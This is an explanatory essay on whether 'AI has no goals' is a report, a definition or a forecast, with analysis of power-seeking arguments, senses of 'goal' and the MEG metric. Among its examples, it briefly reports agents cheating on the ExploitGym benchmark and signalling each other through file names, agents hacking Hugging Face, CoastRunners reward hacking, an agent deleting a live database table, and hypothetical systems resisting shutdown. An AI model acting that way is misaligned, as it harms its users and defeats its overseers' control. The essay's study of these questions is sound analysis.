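# "AI has no goals": report, definition or forecast

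## Three things "AI has no goals" can mean

"AI has no goals" is a common reply to the view that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. It specifically addresses takeover risk, the risk that AI systems gain and keep power against human wishes while pursuing their own goals or goals given to them. On this view, a system without goals has no reason to take over. Self-driving cars have killed pedestrians and propagandists have spread AI-generated images, but such harms can occur whether or not AI has goals.

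Some specialists also say that AI has no goals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in which a panel of 272 experts gave ratings and comments over several rounds. One risk it listed was AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. Some panellists objected that AI lacks true goals, and one blamed the harm on "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals". Another panellist took the opposite view, that when a system works through a subtask on a checklist it wrote for itself, say while converting a database for someone, the subtask is still an AI goal and can conflict with a human one.

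People who argue like this may mean different things by "AI has no goals", because the sentence doesn't specify which systems it covers or when. It can be a report on the systems that exist now, a definition of a kind of system that someone could build, or a prediction about future systems. Each use needs its own evidence, so an argument that switches from one to another can look valid without supporting its conclusion.

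### The risk argument

Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the case for takeover risk, which they call the Problem of Power-Seeking. In outline it goes like this:

1. Someone builds a highly capable AI system that has a goal.
2. Certain subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, help with almost any goal, so the system pursues them.
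3. Humans who want to switch the system off, correct it or limit its resources now stand in its way.
4. If the system is capable enough to win that conflict, humans lose control, perhaps permanently.

Step 2 contains most of the theory. Philosophers distinguish a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, from an instrumental subgoal, which it pursues as a means to some further goal. The instrumental subgoals that matter here are the "convergent" ones, which would help with a very wide range of final goals. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help it by paying for research assistants and for computers to search through possible proofs. Staying switched on would also help, because the system can't prove theorems when it is off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that none of this involves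 hostility. It adds that whether resources or continued operation are useful to a system depends on its objective and the constraints around it, so it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models step 2 mathematically. The agent faces a decision tree and has a utility function, which assigns each final outcome a number between 0 and 1. It always takes the branch with the highest expected utility. To represent ignorance about what the agent wants, Tarsney draws the utility function at random, favouring no outcome over any other, and asks whether the agent is more likely than not to seek power. The answer is yes, but the result has limited predictive value because in many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by how much power they offer without already knowing its final goals. It is more predictive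 when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

Tarsney's model takes the utility function as an input, so its proofs can't show that anyone will build an agent that has one. The "AI has no goals" reply disputes step 1, and if step 1 is false, the rest of the argument fails whatever the theorems establish. Bales and colleagues concede that the assumption that AI systems will have goals "may deserve further scrutiny". The philosophers Gallow and Thorstad, whom Tarsney discusses, instead dispute step 2. Gallow accepts that some subgoals help with most goals but doubts that power is among them, and Thorstad argues that the existing theorems don't establish what their authors wanted.

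### Base models, assistants and agents

A system is goal-directed if it reliably steers towards an outcome and adjusts to changes and obstacles. An agent is a goal-directed system that chooses and carries out actions with limited supervision. Agency comes in degrees. A thermostat steers towards a set temperature, while a chess program steers towards checkmate by planning many moves ahead. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines the degree of agency by how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". In its example, a user wants help baking a chocolate cake tonight. A system that only answers questions would provide a recipe, whereas an agentic assistant would work out the ingredients, find sellers, buy what is missing and have it delivered with a printed recipe.

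Most of today's debate is about language models, a term that covers at least three different things. A base model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, one word or fragment of a word at a time. When given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. To make an assistant, developers train the base model further on example conversations and ratings of its answers, until it responds to requests fairly consistently. An assistant in a chat window still produces an answer and then waits for the next message.

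Running the assistant as an agent takes some extra software. In Tarsney's description, a user gives an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and the software carries out the plan and updates it as results come back. The model can then take a hundred steps instead of one. Developers also train models on long tasks and reward the attempts that succeed, so agents now differ from assistants in their training as well as their software. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety* that the first chatbots responded to a prompt and stopped, while their successors browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects.

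A company can therefore use the same network in a chatbot and in an agent that runs for hours. A critic who says "it only predicts text" may be right about the base model but wrong about the agent built from it.

### Three readings

Logicians call it equivocation when a word changes meaning partway through an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a familiar example: death is the end of life; the end of life is happiness; therefore, to die is to be happy. "End" means finish in the first premise and purpose in the second. Each premise is acceptable by itself, but the conclusion seems to follow only if the reader misses the switch.

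The systems that "AI has no goals" refers to can also change while the words keep their dictionary meanings, which is a less noticeable switch. The table states each reading in a way that rules this out.

| | Descriptive reading | Design reading | Forecast reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | No AI system in use in December 2026 has goals. | A system built to this specification has no goals. | No advanced AI system that people go on to build will have goals. |
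| Date | A stated day, month or year, up to the present | None | A stated future period |
| Systems it covers | Those that exist at that date | Anything that meets the specification, including things nobody has built | Every advanced system that people in fact build in that period |
| What would make it true | How those systems behave and work inside | The definition itself; for the added claim that someone could build one, a working example | What developers choose to build, and what their training methods turn out to produce |
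| What would refute it | One goal-directed system in use at that date | Nothing refutes the definition; a proof, or a long record of failure, would count against the claim that someone could build one | One advanced goal-directed system in that period; until then, only evidence about where development is heading |

Experiments can test the descriptive reading. A researcher can give a system a task, block the usual route, and see whether it finds another, then change the target and see whether the behaviour changes with it. But the results are harder to interpret than to collect. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) says the field has no agreed methods or benchmarks for assessing the autonomy of such systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the deeper problem that a capable system with a bad objective may behave helpfully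 because doing so serves that objective. Good behaviour therefore becomes weaker evidence about a system's objective as systems improve. The paper also calls the current evidence of deliberate scheming by AI limited and often anecdotal.

Reports of this kind also go out of date. Shavit and colleagues wrote when GPT-4 was new, and they judged it very different from the AI agents of popular imagination, though they saw no clear line between the two. Levine wrote in September 2026, two months after hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them that goal. Someone who formed a view of AI in the GPT-4 period and never revised it is making a descriptive claim about the AI of that period.

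On the design reading, the questions are what would count as a system without goals and whether anyone can build a useful one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), on the path from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, discusses "oracles", systems that answer questions, possibly at a superhuman level, without pursuing goals of their own. Bales and colleagues cite Drexler's 2019 argument that advanced AI without goals is both possible and desirable. However, *From AGI to ASI* points out that an oracle whose only aim is to reduce its own prediction errors still has an incentive to make the world more predictable and to steer its users towards questions with predictable answers. One could respond that such an oracle has a goal and so never met the definition. But then a buyer can't tell from the name "oracle" whether a product meets it.

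Read as a forecast, the claim depends on what people will do, and some researchers directly dispute it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) lists as a key point that superintelligent AI is very likely to show goal-oriented behaviour. MIRI is a research institute that expects such AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *From AGI to ASI* takes a milder position, allowing that AI may not need to be agentic to reach superhuman performance but predicting that the systems with the most impact will probably be autonomous agents. Tarsney similarly considers it open to debate whether a sufficiently capable system must be an agent, but thinks people will probably choose to build increasingly agentic ones.

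Someone can consistently accept the design reading and reject the forecast. The opposite combination is also consistent, though less common. For example, a person might believe that today's agents pursue goals and that governments will outlaw them before they become dangerous. Evidence for one reading is therefore not automatically evidence for the others.

### Why English hides the difference

"AI has no goals" is ambiguous partly because English uses the simple present both for current states that may change, as in "The fridge has no milk," and for facts that hold at any time, as in "Helium has no smell." A listener can't tell from the grammar which kind of claim is meant.

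The missing article makes the sentence more ambiguous. Philosophers of language call sentences such as "tigers are striped" generics. They express a generalisation about a kind, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, they carry no information about how many members of the kind have the property. "All" or "most" can answer the question of how many ravens are black, but "ravens are black" can't. Some generics have a mass noun as their subject, as in "gold is a metal" or "nicotine is highly addictive", and "AI" without an article works in the same way. It names a kind of thing without specifying a model, product or year.

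A bare "AI" can also refer to a particular case, as in "AI wrote this email". The predicate usually determines whether it means a particular case or AI in general. Linguists distinguish passing states, such as being on the lawn, from lasting traits, such as being striped. "Tigers are on the lawn" is about some tigers, while "tigers are striped" is about tigers in general. Having no goals sounds like a trait, so listeners will tend to hear "AI has no goals" as a claim about AI in general, even from a speaker who has only tried this year's chatbots.

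Ariel Cohen observes in *Genericity* that generics are lawlike, which means they reach beyond the cases anyone has checked. Even if every Supreme Court judge turned out to have an even Social Security number, it would be odd to say "Supreme Court judges have an even Social Security number," because nothing makes it so. "Supreme Court judges are appointed by the President" is fine, because a law makes it so. On one theory Cohen mentions, a generic has to hold across a range of possible futures as well as in the present. If that is right, a speaker who means "AI has no goals" as a generic has already made a kind of forecast. And if the systems of some year lacked goals only because nobody had yet connected them to tools, the sentence would be true of every case so far by accident, like the one about Social Security numbers.

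Listeners can take a generic statement to cover nearly every case, even though people will accept the same statement when it holds for far fewer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which psychologists told people what share of an invented animal species had some property. People often accepted the generic when the share was 50 or 30 per cent, and sometimes when it was 10. Other participants heard only the generic and had to guess the share, and their guesses often approached 100 per cent. The experiments concerned animals, and people might interpret a negative sentence about a technology differently. Most people reject "ducks don't lay eggs", for instance, although more than half of all ducks lay none.

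The same grammar can also make claims about AI's dangers easier to accept. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" even though only about one tick in a hundred does, and one explanation is that they accept generics more readily when the property is dangerous. They might likewise accept "AI seeks power" because of a few alarming incidents. For both this claim and "AI has no goals", the remedy is a sentence that states how many systems, which ones, and when.

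### The argument under each reading

In its usual form the argument from "no goals" to safety has three lines.

1. AI has no goals.
2. If a system has no goals, it poses no takeover risk.
3. Therefore, advanced AI poses no takeover risk.

Line 2, the safety conditional, may be true, or even true by definition, and can be granted for now. The argument is valid in form, since if everything in a class lacks goals, and whatever lacks goals is safe, then everything in that class is safe. But lines 1 and 3 have to be about the same class. In the version above, line 3 is about advanced AI, present and future, while line 1 doesn't specify a class.

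Take the descriptive reading and hold it fixed.

1. No AI system in use in December 2026 has goals.
2. If a system has no goals, it poses no takeover risk.
3. Therefore, no AI system in use in December 2026 poses a takeover risk.

This argument is valid, and if line 1 were true, its conclusion would be useful because a regulator would know that no system now running needs to be switched off on these grounds. The conclusion would not apply to systems released later.

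The design reading gives a conclusion without a date.

1. A system built to this specification has no goals.
2. If a system has no goals, it poses no takeover risk.
3. Therefore, a system built to this specification poses no takeover risk.

Again the reasoning holds, and it should interest an engineer looking for a safe design. But a specification restrains only the people who follow it, and the conclusion would remain true even if every company built something else.

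Only the forecast reading reaches the conclusion that the speaker wanted.

1. No advanced AI system that people go on to build will have goals.
2. If a system has no goals, it poses no takeover risk.
3. Therefore, no advanced AI system that people go on to build will pose a takeover risk.

Here the conclusion is strong enough. Line 1 is a prediction about what companies and governments will decide, and about training methods whose results surprise the people who use them. It may be correct, but MIRI and others disagree on exactly this point, so it needs an argument, which neither a report on present systems nor a definition supplies.

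A defender can keep the descriptive or the design reading and add a bridging premise that connects it to the forecast reading. For the descriptive reading, the premise might be that future advanced systems will lack goals if present ones do. For the design reading, it might be that people will build advanced AI only to the goal-free specification. Either addition makes the argument valid, because the premises together now entail the forecast reading, but the new premise needs its own support. It also has to hold for every advanced system, not just most of them. If developers build 99 advanced systems to the specification and one that departs from it, the argument doesn't show that the last one lacks goals.

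The broadest bridging premise is that software by its nature cannot have goals. If true, it would establish both the descriptive and the forecast readings. Levine calls this premise an "old reflex" that is sound for calculators and compilers but increasingly unhelpful for predicting what AI agents do. Whether it is false depends on what "goal" means. Someone who uses the word only for felt desire can keep the premise, but must then explain why an AI would need felt desire to take over.

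A more modest defender might give up certainty and say that present systems are some evidence about future ones. This inference is reasonable, but it yields only a probability, which depends on how strong the reasons are for expecting future systems to resemble present ones. "Advanced AI poses no takeover risk" is a much stronger claim.

The other side can equivocate too. In the argument "A capable agent with a goal would seek power; AI is a capable agent with a goal; so AI will seek power", the first premise is a definition, the second is a generic statement about AI, and the conclusion is a forecast. The forecast needs separate evidence that people will build such agents and that power would serve the goals those agents end up with.

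### Two tests

One way to tell these meanings apart is to add a date. "As of December 2026, AI has no goals" is a report, and a listener can ask which systems the speaker has examined. "In 2040, AI will still have no goals" is a forecast, and a listener can ask how the speaker knows. A date adds nothing to a definition, so "As of December 2026, a system without goals has no goals" sounds as strange as "As of December 2026, triangles have three sides".

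Sometimes a single word that is easy to miss dates the claim. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that current AI systems work as tools, which respond to individual prompts and don't maintain objectives across interactions. "Current" meant August 2025. The same paper argues that economic pressure pushes tools towards agency, so anyone who quotes the sentence about tools as reassurance about the future leaves out the paper's forecast.

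The other test is to ask what observation would make the speaker withdraw the claim. Someone reporting on present systems should be able to name one, such as an agent that keeps finding new routes to the same result after its operators have closed the old ones. Someone making a forecast should point to what companies build and sell, or to a change in the law. If the speaker answers that the machine would only be following its programming whatever it did, no observation would count against the claim, and the speaker is using it as a definition. That definition can still be useful, but it gives no information about what a machine will do next.

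The same question applies to someone who believes that an AI system secretly seeks power. If the system accepts shutdown in a thousand trials, the believer may reply that it is only pretending. That could be true, since a capable system might have reason to pretend. But for the claim to remain a report, the believer then has to name some other observation that would count against it, perhaps one from inside the network.

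This test would show what kind of disagreement the two panellists in the Delphi study had. One could show the other a full log of an agent working through its own checklist against its user's wishes. If neither changed their mind, because one called the behaviour a goal and the other called it an imprint of human values, their disagreement would be about the word "goal" rather than the machine.

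## What counts as a goal, and which sense the danger needs

The word "goal" also has at least four senses in arguments about AI. A system can have a goal in one sense and lack it in another, so "AI has no goals" is incomplete unless the speaker specifies both a sense and a date.

### Four senses of "goal"

Felt desire is wanting that involves experience or caring, as when a thirsty dog wants water. People who say that a computer can't really want anything usually have this sense in mind. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, notes that "want" meant "lack" in the 13th century, "need" in the 15th and "desire" only in the 18th. People still say that a motor wants a tune-up, meaning that it needs one. They also say that a cat wants in when it scratches at the door, without needing to know what the cat feels.

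An attributed goal is one that an observer ascribes to a system because doing so helps to predict it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. The observer treats the system as if it had beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what it should do given them. If the predictions succeed, the ascription is justified. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarises the idea as the view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only a matter of how well that description models it.

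Steering is the tendency that makes a system goal-directed, and an experimenter can measure it. It doesn't depend on what else the observer knows, whereas attributing a goal to the system partly does. A programmer who could trace every line of a chess program wouldn't need to think of it as wanting to win, but its opponent could hardly manage without that idea. Both could confirm that the program steers towards checkmate by setting up difficult positions.

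The mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom Cheung quotes, defines AI's wants as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". This definition combines attribution with steering and explicitly excludes felt urges. Gowers puts the probability that AI has wants in this sense at basically 100 per cent. That figure is reasonable for such an undemanding definition, but most of the uncertainty then lies in the next factor in his calculation, the probability that an AI with wants of this kind wants to kill us.

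A lasting objective is one that a system holds over time and across situations. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) makes this part of its definition of goal-directedness, the property of systems that "pursue goals consistently over long time periods". Many systems steer towards an outcome without having a lasting objective. A navigation app, for example, finds a way round a closed road to reach a destination, but stops steering towards that destination once the driver arrives.

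### Thermostat, chess program, base model, coding agent

The four senses give different answers for familiar systems.

| | Felt desire | Attributed goal | Steering | Lasting objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Hardly anyone thinks so | Adds little, because the mechanism is easy to predict directly | Yes, by a single means | Keeps its set temperature for years, but only where the mechanism happens to work |
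| Chess program | Hardly anyone thinks so | Yes; asking what would win predicts its moves | Yes, on the board | No; the pursuit ends with the game |
| Base language model | Disputed, with no agreed test | Predicts the characters in its text better than the model itself | Little sign of it beyond the text | No; a new prompt can bring a new character |
| Coding agent | Disputed, with no agreed test | Yes; asking what would finish the task predicts many of its steps | Yes, through files, tools and error messages | Usually as long as the task; longer with memory or standing instructions |

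The thermostat shows why duration alone doesn't make a lasting objective. It may hold a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit for decades, yet a hairdryer pointed at its sensor will make it switch off the heating in a freezing room. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a spectrum that runs from this device, through a thermostat that also controls the windows, to a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at that same temperature. The number of people who might want to stop the machine grows with the range of means it uses.

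The base language model is the hardest case to classify. If it continues a detective story, it may write a murderer who is planning an escape, and a reader can best predict the next page by asking what the murderer wants. That goal belongs to the character, and it is gone when the same network continues a recipe instead. A coding agent built from that network can respond to the effects of its own actions. If a test fails, for example, it can read the error message and try another library. We need measurements to know how well today's agents do this.

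### Whose goal it is

People who say that AI has no goals "of its own" are usually talking about where a goal came from, which is separate from all four senses. A user can assign a goal in a sentence, a developer can specify one through training rewards, and training can also leave a system with a goal that nobody chose.

Hadshar gives an example in which the specified goal differed from the intended one. OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to collect the most points by driving in a circle, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. Hadshar also reviews a second kind of failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training and diverges from it only after release. In 2023, the evidence for goal misgeneralisation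 was sparse and open to interpretation.

An assigned goal can also lead to actions that nobody assigned. Cheung recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had trained the agents to be very persistent, and those with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. One asked the others for help through file names in a shared cache.

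The origin of a system's goal makes no difference to takeover risk. If a system seizes control of a power grid, the danger is the same whether it did so to finish an assigned job or to pursue a goal of its own.

### Putting a number on steering

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. Their running example is a mouse with a block of cheese to its left or its right, each equally likely. The mouse can see the cheese and moves one way or the other. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which an observer predicts the mouse better by supposing that it is after the cheese than by guessing at random:

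$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, meaning the probability with which it takes each action in each situation. $U$ is the utility function the observer suspects it of pursuing. $D$ ranges over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information the system has at each one, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The set $\Pi_U$ contains hypothetical policies for every level of success at $U$, from the worst possible to the best. Each is the most random policy, as measured by entropy, that reaches its level, so it builds in no assumption about the system except how well it does at $U$.

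To compute the score, the observer takes the logarithm of the probability that one of these hypothetical policies gave to each thing the system did, and subtracts the logarithm of the probability under random guessing. The observer adds up these differences over all the decisions and averages the total over the situations that arise. The final score is the total for the hypothetical policy that predicts best.

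The mouse makes one decision between two options, so random guessing gives each a probability of one half and an average log probability of ln 0.5, which is −0.693. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best hypothetical policy does the same, and its average log probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, which is −0.325. The score is the difference, −0.325 − (−0.693), or about 0.37.

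| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 (ln 2) |
| 90% of the time | 0.37 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| 50%, like a coin toss | 0 |
| Never | 0.69 |

One mistake in ten cuts the score nearly in half, because a confident prediction is penalized heavily when it fails. In the last row, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither record is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for policies that do worse than random.

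They also ran the measure on CliffWorld, a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal region from one square to four, the score for pursuing that goal fell even though the agent still played optimally, because succeeding at something easy is weak evidence of aiming at it.

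MEG measures the evidence of steering in some behaviour, not how clever or dangerous the system is. The highest possible score rises with the number of decisions and options. A thermostat that makes one on-or-off decision a minute can score at most about 998 over a day, while a chess program that picks from 30 moves 40 times in a game can score at most about 136. A low score can also mislead if the observer has picked the wrong outcome. For example, an agent that takes instructions may do something different every day, and so look aimless to someone who leaves the instructions out of the calculation.

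### A sense in which everything has a goal

If having a goal requires felt desire, then perhaps no machine has one. The opposite mistake is to define "goal" so loosely that everything has one.

An old argument for AI risk starts from coherence theorems, which say that an agent whose choices don't fit the maximisation of expected utility is using a dominated strategy, one that some other strategy never does worse than and sometimes beats. A very intelligent agent would avoid such strategies, so we should expect it to look like an expected utility maximiser, and many researchers think that expected utility maximisers are dangerous. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah objects that every possible agent meets this description. For any policy, one can define a utility function $U(h,a)$ that equals 1 if the policy would take action $a$ after the history $h$, and 0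 otherwise. The policy maximises this function at every step, so even a robot that lies on the floor twitching counts as an expected utility maximiser.

Shah's construction shows that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the fact that an AI does so can't by itself be a reason for alarm. Saying that every system maximises something is also a weak reply to "AI has no goals", because in that sense rocks have goals too. Shah left open a separate argument, that people are likely to build goal-directed agents on purpose.

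Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the construction but thinks people infer too much from it. A forecast depends on which behaviours are likely, and a pressure can make some behaviours more likely without making any impossible. Grace also argues that coherence depends on what happens inside a system. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades to a 7-dollar one that adds morning classes, and then saves a dollar by switching to evening-only access. Some strange utility function fits that sequence. But if the assistant in fact prefers its user to have more money and better gym access, its preferences conflict, and it or its makers have a reason to fix them. Grace expects the corrected version to waste less and so to steer outcomes more forcefully.

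She doesn't claim that this makes advanced AI goal-directed, since nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and humans have stayed incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years. Her argument also depends on the system already having something like preferences, so it supports a tendency among systems with goals of a sort and applies much less to systems with none.

A usable measure has to exclude Shah's trick. MacDermott and colleagues note that if an observer may choose any utility function over a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little. They avoid this by looking at outcomes outside the actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. A robot whose twitches don't affect the chosen outcome then scores exactly 0. Xu and Rivera compare how likely a policy is to arise as a good solution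 to a randomly drawn reward function with how likely it is to be picked at random. In one version, only a few states carry a reward, so choosing good actions requires looking several steps ahead. In their toy environments, higher-scoring policies stood still less often and kept more states within reach, which fits earlier theoretical work on power-seeking. But the environments had only ten states, so this result is more a check on the definition than evidence about AI.

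### What the danger needs

In the risk argument, a system pursues subgoals such as staying switched on because they serve its goal. An attributed goal isn't enough. Grace imagines a house-tidying robot made of a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". An owner could predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants a tidy house, and within that house it would even steer towards tidiness. But it doesn't search for ways to make the house tidy, so there is no reason to expect it to discover that locking the owner out would help. The argument applies only to systems that find new ways to reach a goal in situations their designers didn't foresee.

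The objective also has to be long-term, like an instruction to maximise a company's revenue, which has no end date. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Short-term objectives can still cause smaller conflicts. An agent with two hours left on a task has some reason to avoid being switched off during those two hours, but little reason to seek power that would only be useful in ten years.

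These requirements come in degrees, and Grace complains that the usual argument leaves this out. Perfect utility maximisation takes more computation than any physical system could perform, so every real system falls short of it, and nobody has shown how far short is safe. She describes a possible future in which AI systems behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, who makes strategic plans and forecasts but doesn't try to manipulate everybody's brains. Those systems would have goals by most people's standards but might never try to take over.

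Testing for a lasting objective needn't take years. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent affects a later outcome only through some earlier state of the world, it must look at least as goal-directed towards the earlier state. A system that steers towards next week's outcome will therefore also appear to steer towards tomorrow's.

This list of requirements leaves out felt desire because an AI could be dangerous without it. Suppose an AI that runs a company's computers blocks every attempt to replace it because a replacement would earn less revenue. If its makers then established that it felt nothing, the staff would still be locked out of their own network. A system that longed to be free but could only display the time might deserve sympathy, but it would pose no takeover risk.

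A defender of "no goals" could reply that feeling matters as a cause of steering. Perhaps only something that cares would keep pursuing an objective for years against resistance, and on one view only living things can care. Chess programs are evidence against the broad claim that relentless pursuit requires feeling, since they pursue checkmate relentlessly and hardly anyone credits them with feelings. They don't refute the narrower claim that pursuing open-ended objectives requires it. But even if the narrower claim is true, the danger lies in the steering, so a lack of feeling would be reassuring only as evidence that an AI won't steer over the long term. Anyone who then observed an AI doing so would have to give up the reassurance.

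Mixing up these senses also makes it harder to notice when a claim about today's AI is being applied to future AI. "Computers don't feel anything" sounds permanently true of software, so listeners have no reason to ask which year it refers to. If the speaker restates it as "AI has no goals" and then concludes that AI won't steer towards power, that conclusion sounds permanent too. But steering can differ from one model to the next, and nothing in the argument shows that it will stay weak.

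### One question, several answers

The Delphi panellists who disagreed about whether AI has goals were answering an ambiguous question. The title of the risk mentioned AI's "own goals", but the definition printed with it was broader and covered AI systems acting in conflict with human goals or values, including through flaws humans introduced during design. Panellists could therefore rate any harmful behaviour, or only behaviour that came from goals they considered the system's own.

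Before the last round, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave panellists an AI-written summary of earlier comments, according to which some experts thought AI "lacks true goals or sentience". That phrase combines goals and sentience as if they were one issue. The panellist who counted a checklist subtask as a goal objected that this was the "most inflexibly anthropomorphic interpretation" of agency, and would call any harmful action outside human intention the pursuit of a goal. In the database example, the harmful action was deleting a table in live use.

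That definition may be too broad. If someone had restored the table and the agent had found another way to delete it, the agent would have been steering towards the deletion. If it had carried on with the job instead, the deletion would look more like a mistake. The panellist who blamed imprinted human values was talking about where goals come from, which doesn't determine whether an agent steers towards them, since people get many of their ambitions from their parents and still act on them.

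Other panellists meant other things by "goals". One doubted that any tools are "so advanced that they can create their own goals yet", which concerns where goals come from and, because of "yet", when tools might create their own. Another expected a growing ecosystem of narrow systems that optimise goals such as profit or user engagement. These systems steer towards goals that they have been assigned. A third rated the companies that supply computing power as extremely vulnerable, because control of that power would help an AI to pursue its own goals. This sense is the closest to the lasting objective in the risk argument.

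The panel's average probability of a catastrophe from AI misalignment by 2030 was about 17 per cent if governments and companies carry on as they are, and 9 per cent with pragmatic mitigations. Those averages combine answers to different questions.

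## Where published arguments change the claim midway

Published arguments rarely switch readings as openly as the textbook example about death and happiness. More often a writer makes a claim about today's systems in one paragraph, talks about the future in another, and leaves the reader to connect them. To check such a text, we can write out the claim with its date and its sense of "goal" everywhere the argument uses it. This check can reveal two faults, though an argument with neither can still be wrong. If the wording has to change between steps and nothing in the text justifies the change, the writer has equivocated. If the wording can stay the same but the conclusion needs another premise, the writer has left that premise unstated, which is a smaller fault because a reader can supply the premise and ask whether it is true.

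### Not alive, so no goals

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a 7,000-word essay called "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, quotes its passage on goals. AI "doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you", Andreessen writes, and the reason he gives is that "it's not alive". He adds that it "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". Written out, the argument is:

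1. Only living things have goals.
2. No AI is alive, and none is going to come alive.
3. Therefore, no AI has goals, and none is going to have them.

Line 1 isn't in the passage, but Andreessen's "because" makes no sense without it. Line 2 combines a report about the present, "It's not alive," with a forecast, the toaster sentence. Since he states the forecast separately, Andreessen doesn't treat a claim about today's systems as a claim about future ones.

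Line 1 is plausible if "goals" means felt desires but false if it means steering towards an outcome, since a chess program steers towards checkmate without being alive. On a charitable reading, the whole passage is about felt desires, and Andreessen is arguing that AI has none and never will, so it will never feel a desire to kill anyone. That argument is valid, and its conclusion may well be true. But Andreessen was trying to calm people who were afraid of what AI might do, and for that he also needs the unstated premise that a machine without felt desires won't steer towards anything lethal. The toaster comparison makes this premise easy to overlook because a toaster is harmless as well as lifeless, whereas a homing torpedo is lifeless but still follows its target.

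Andreessen's other reason for calm, which Shin reports from a podcast, was that AI is still just a "technical development" that responds to prompts. In 2023 this was a fair description of the AI that most people used. It is a less accurate description of the agents that attacked Hugging Face three years later, which also responded to messages from one another. The remark about prompts has therefore become dated, unlike his remark about being alive, and only the latter applies to AI in 2030.

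### Ruling out a motive

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has been sceptical of AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, but several of his best-known objections don't depend on AI having no goals. In a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he made fun of "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". He was dismissing one particular motive that a future AI might have. A tool without that motive could still steer towards an outcome that somebody assigned to it. Pinker doesn't claim there that AI has no goals, so none of the three readings of that phrase fits his remark.

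Commenters who quote the line in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, complain that Pinker has missed the argument about instrumental subgoals. They have a point, since in the risk argument a system seeks power because power is useful for its goal, whether or not it enjoys having it. The line answers that argument only with the unstated premise that nothing seeks power without craving it. It works better against people who think that ambition comes with intelligence. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduces an interview with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Someone can correctly answer no without addressing whether a system that already has a goal would seek power.

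In the autumn of 2026 Pinker argued about these questions with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. That AI clearly has a goal. Someone could call the scenario preposterous because nobody would build such a machine or because it would fail, but neither objection implies that AI has no goals.

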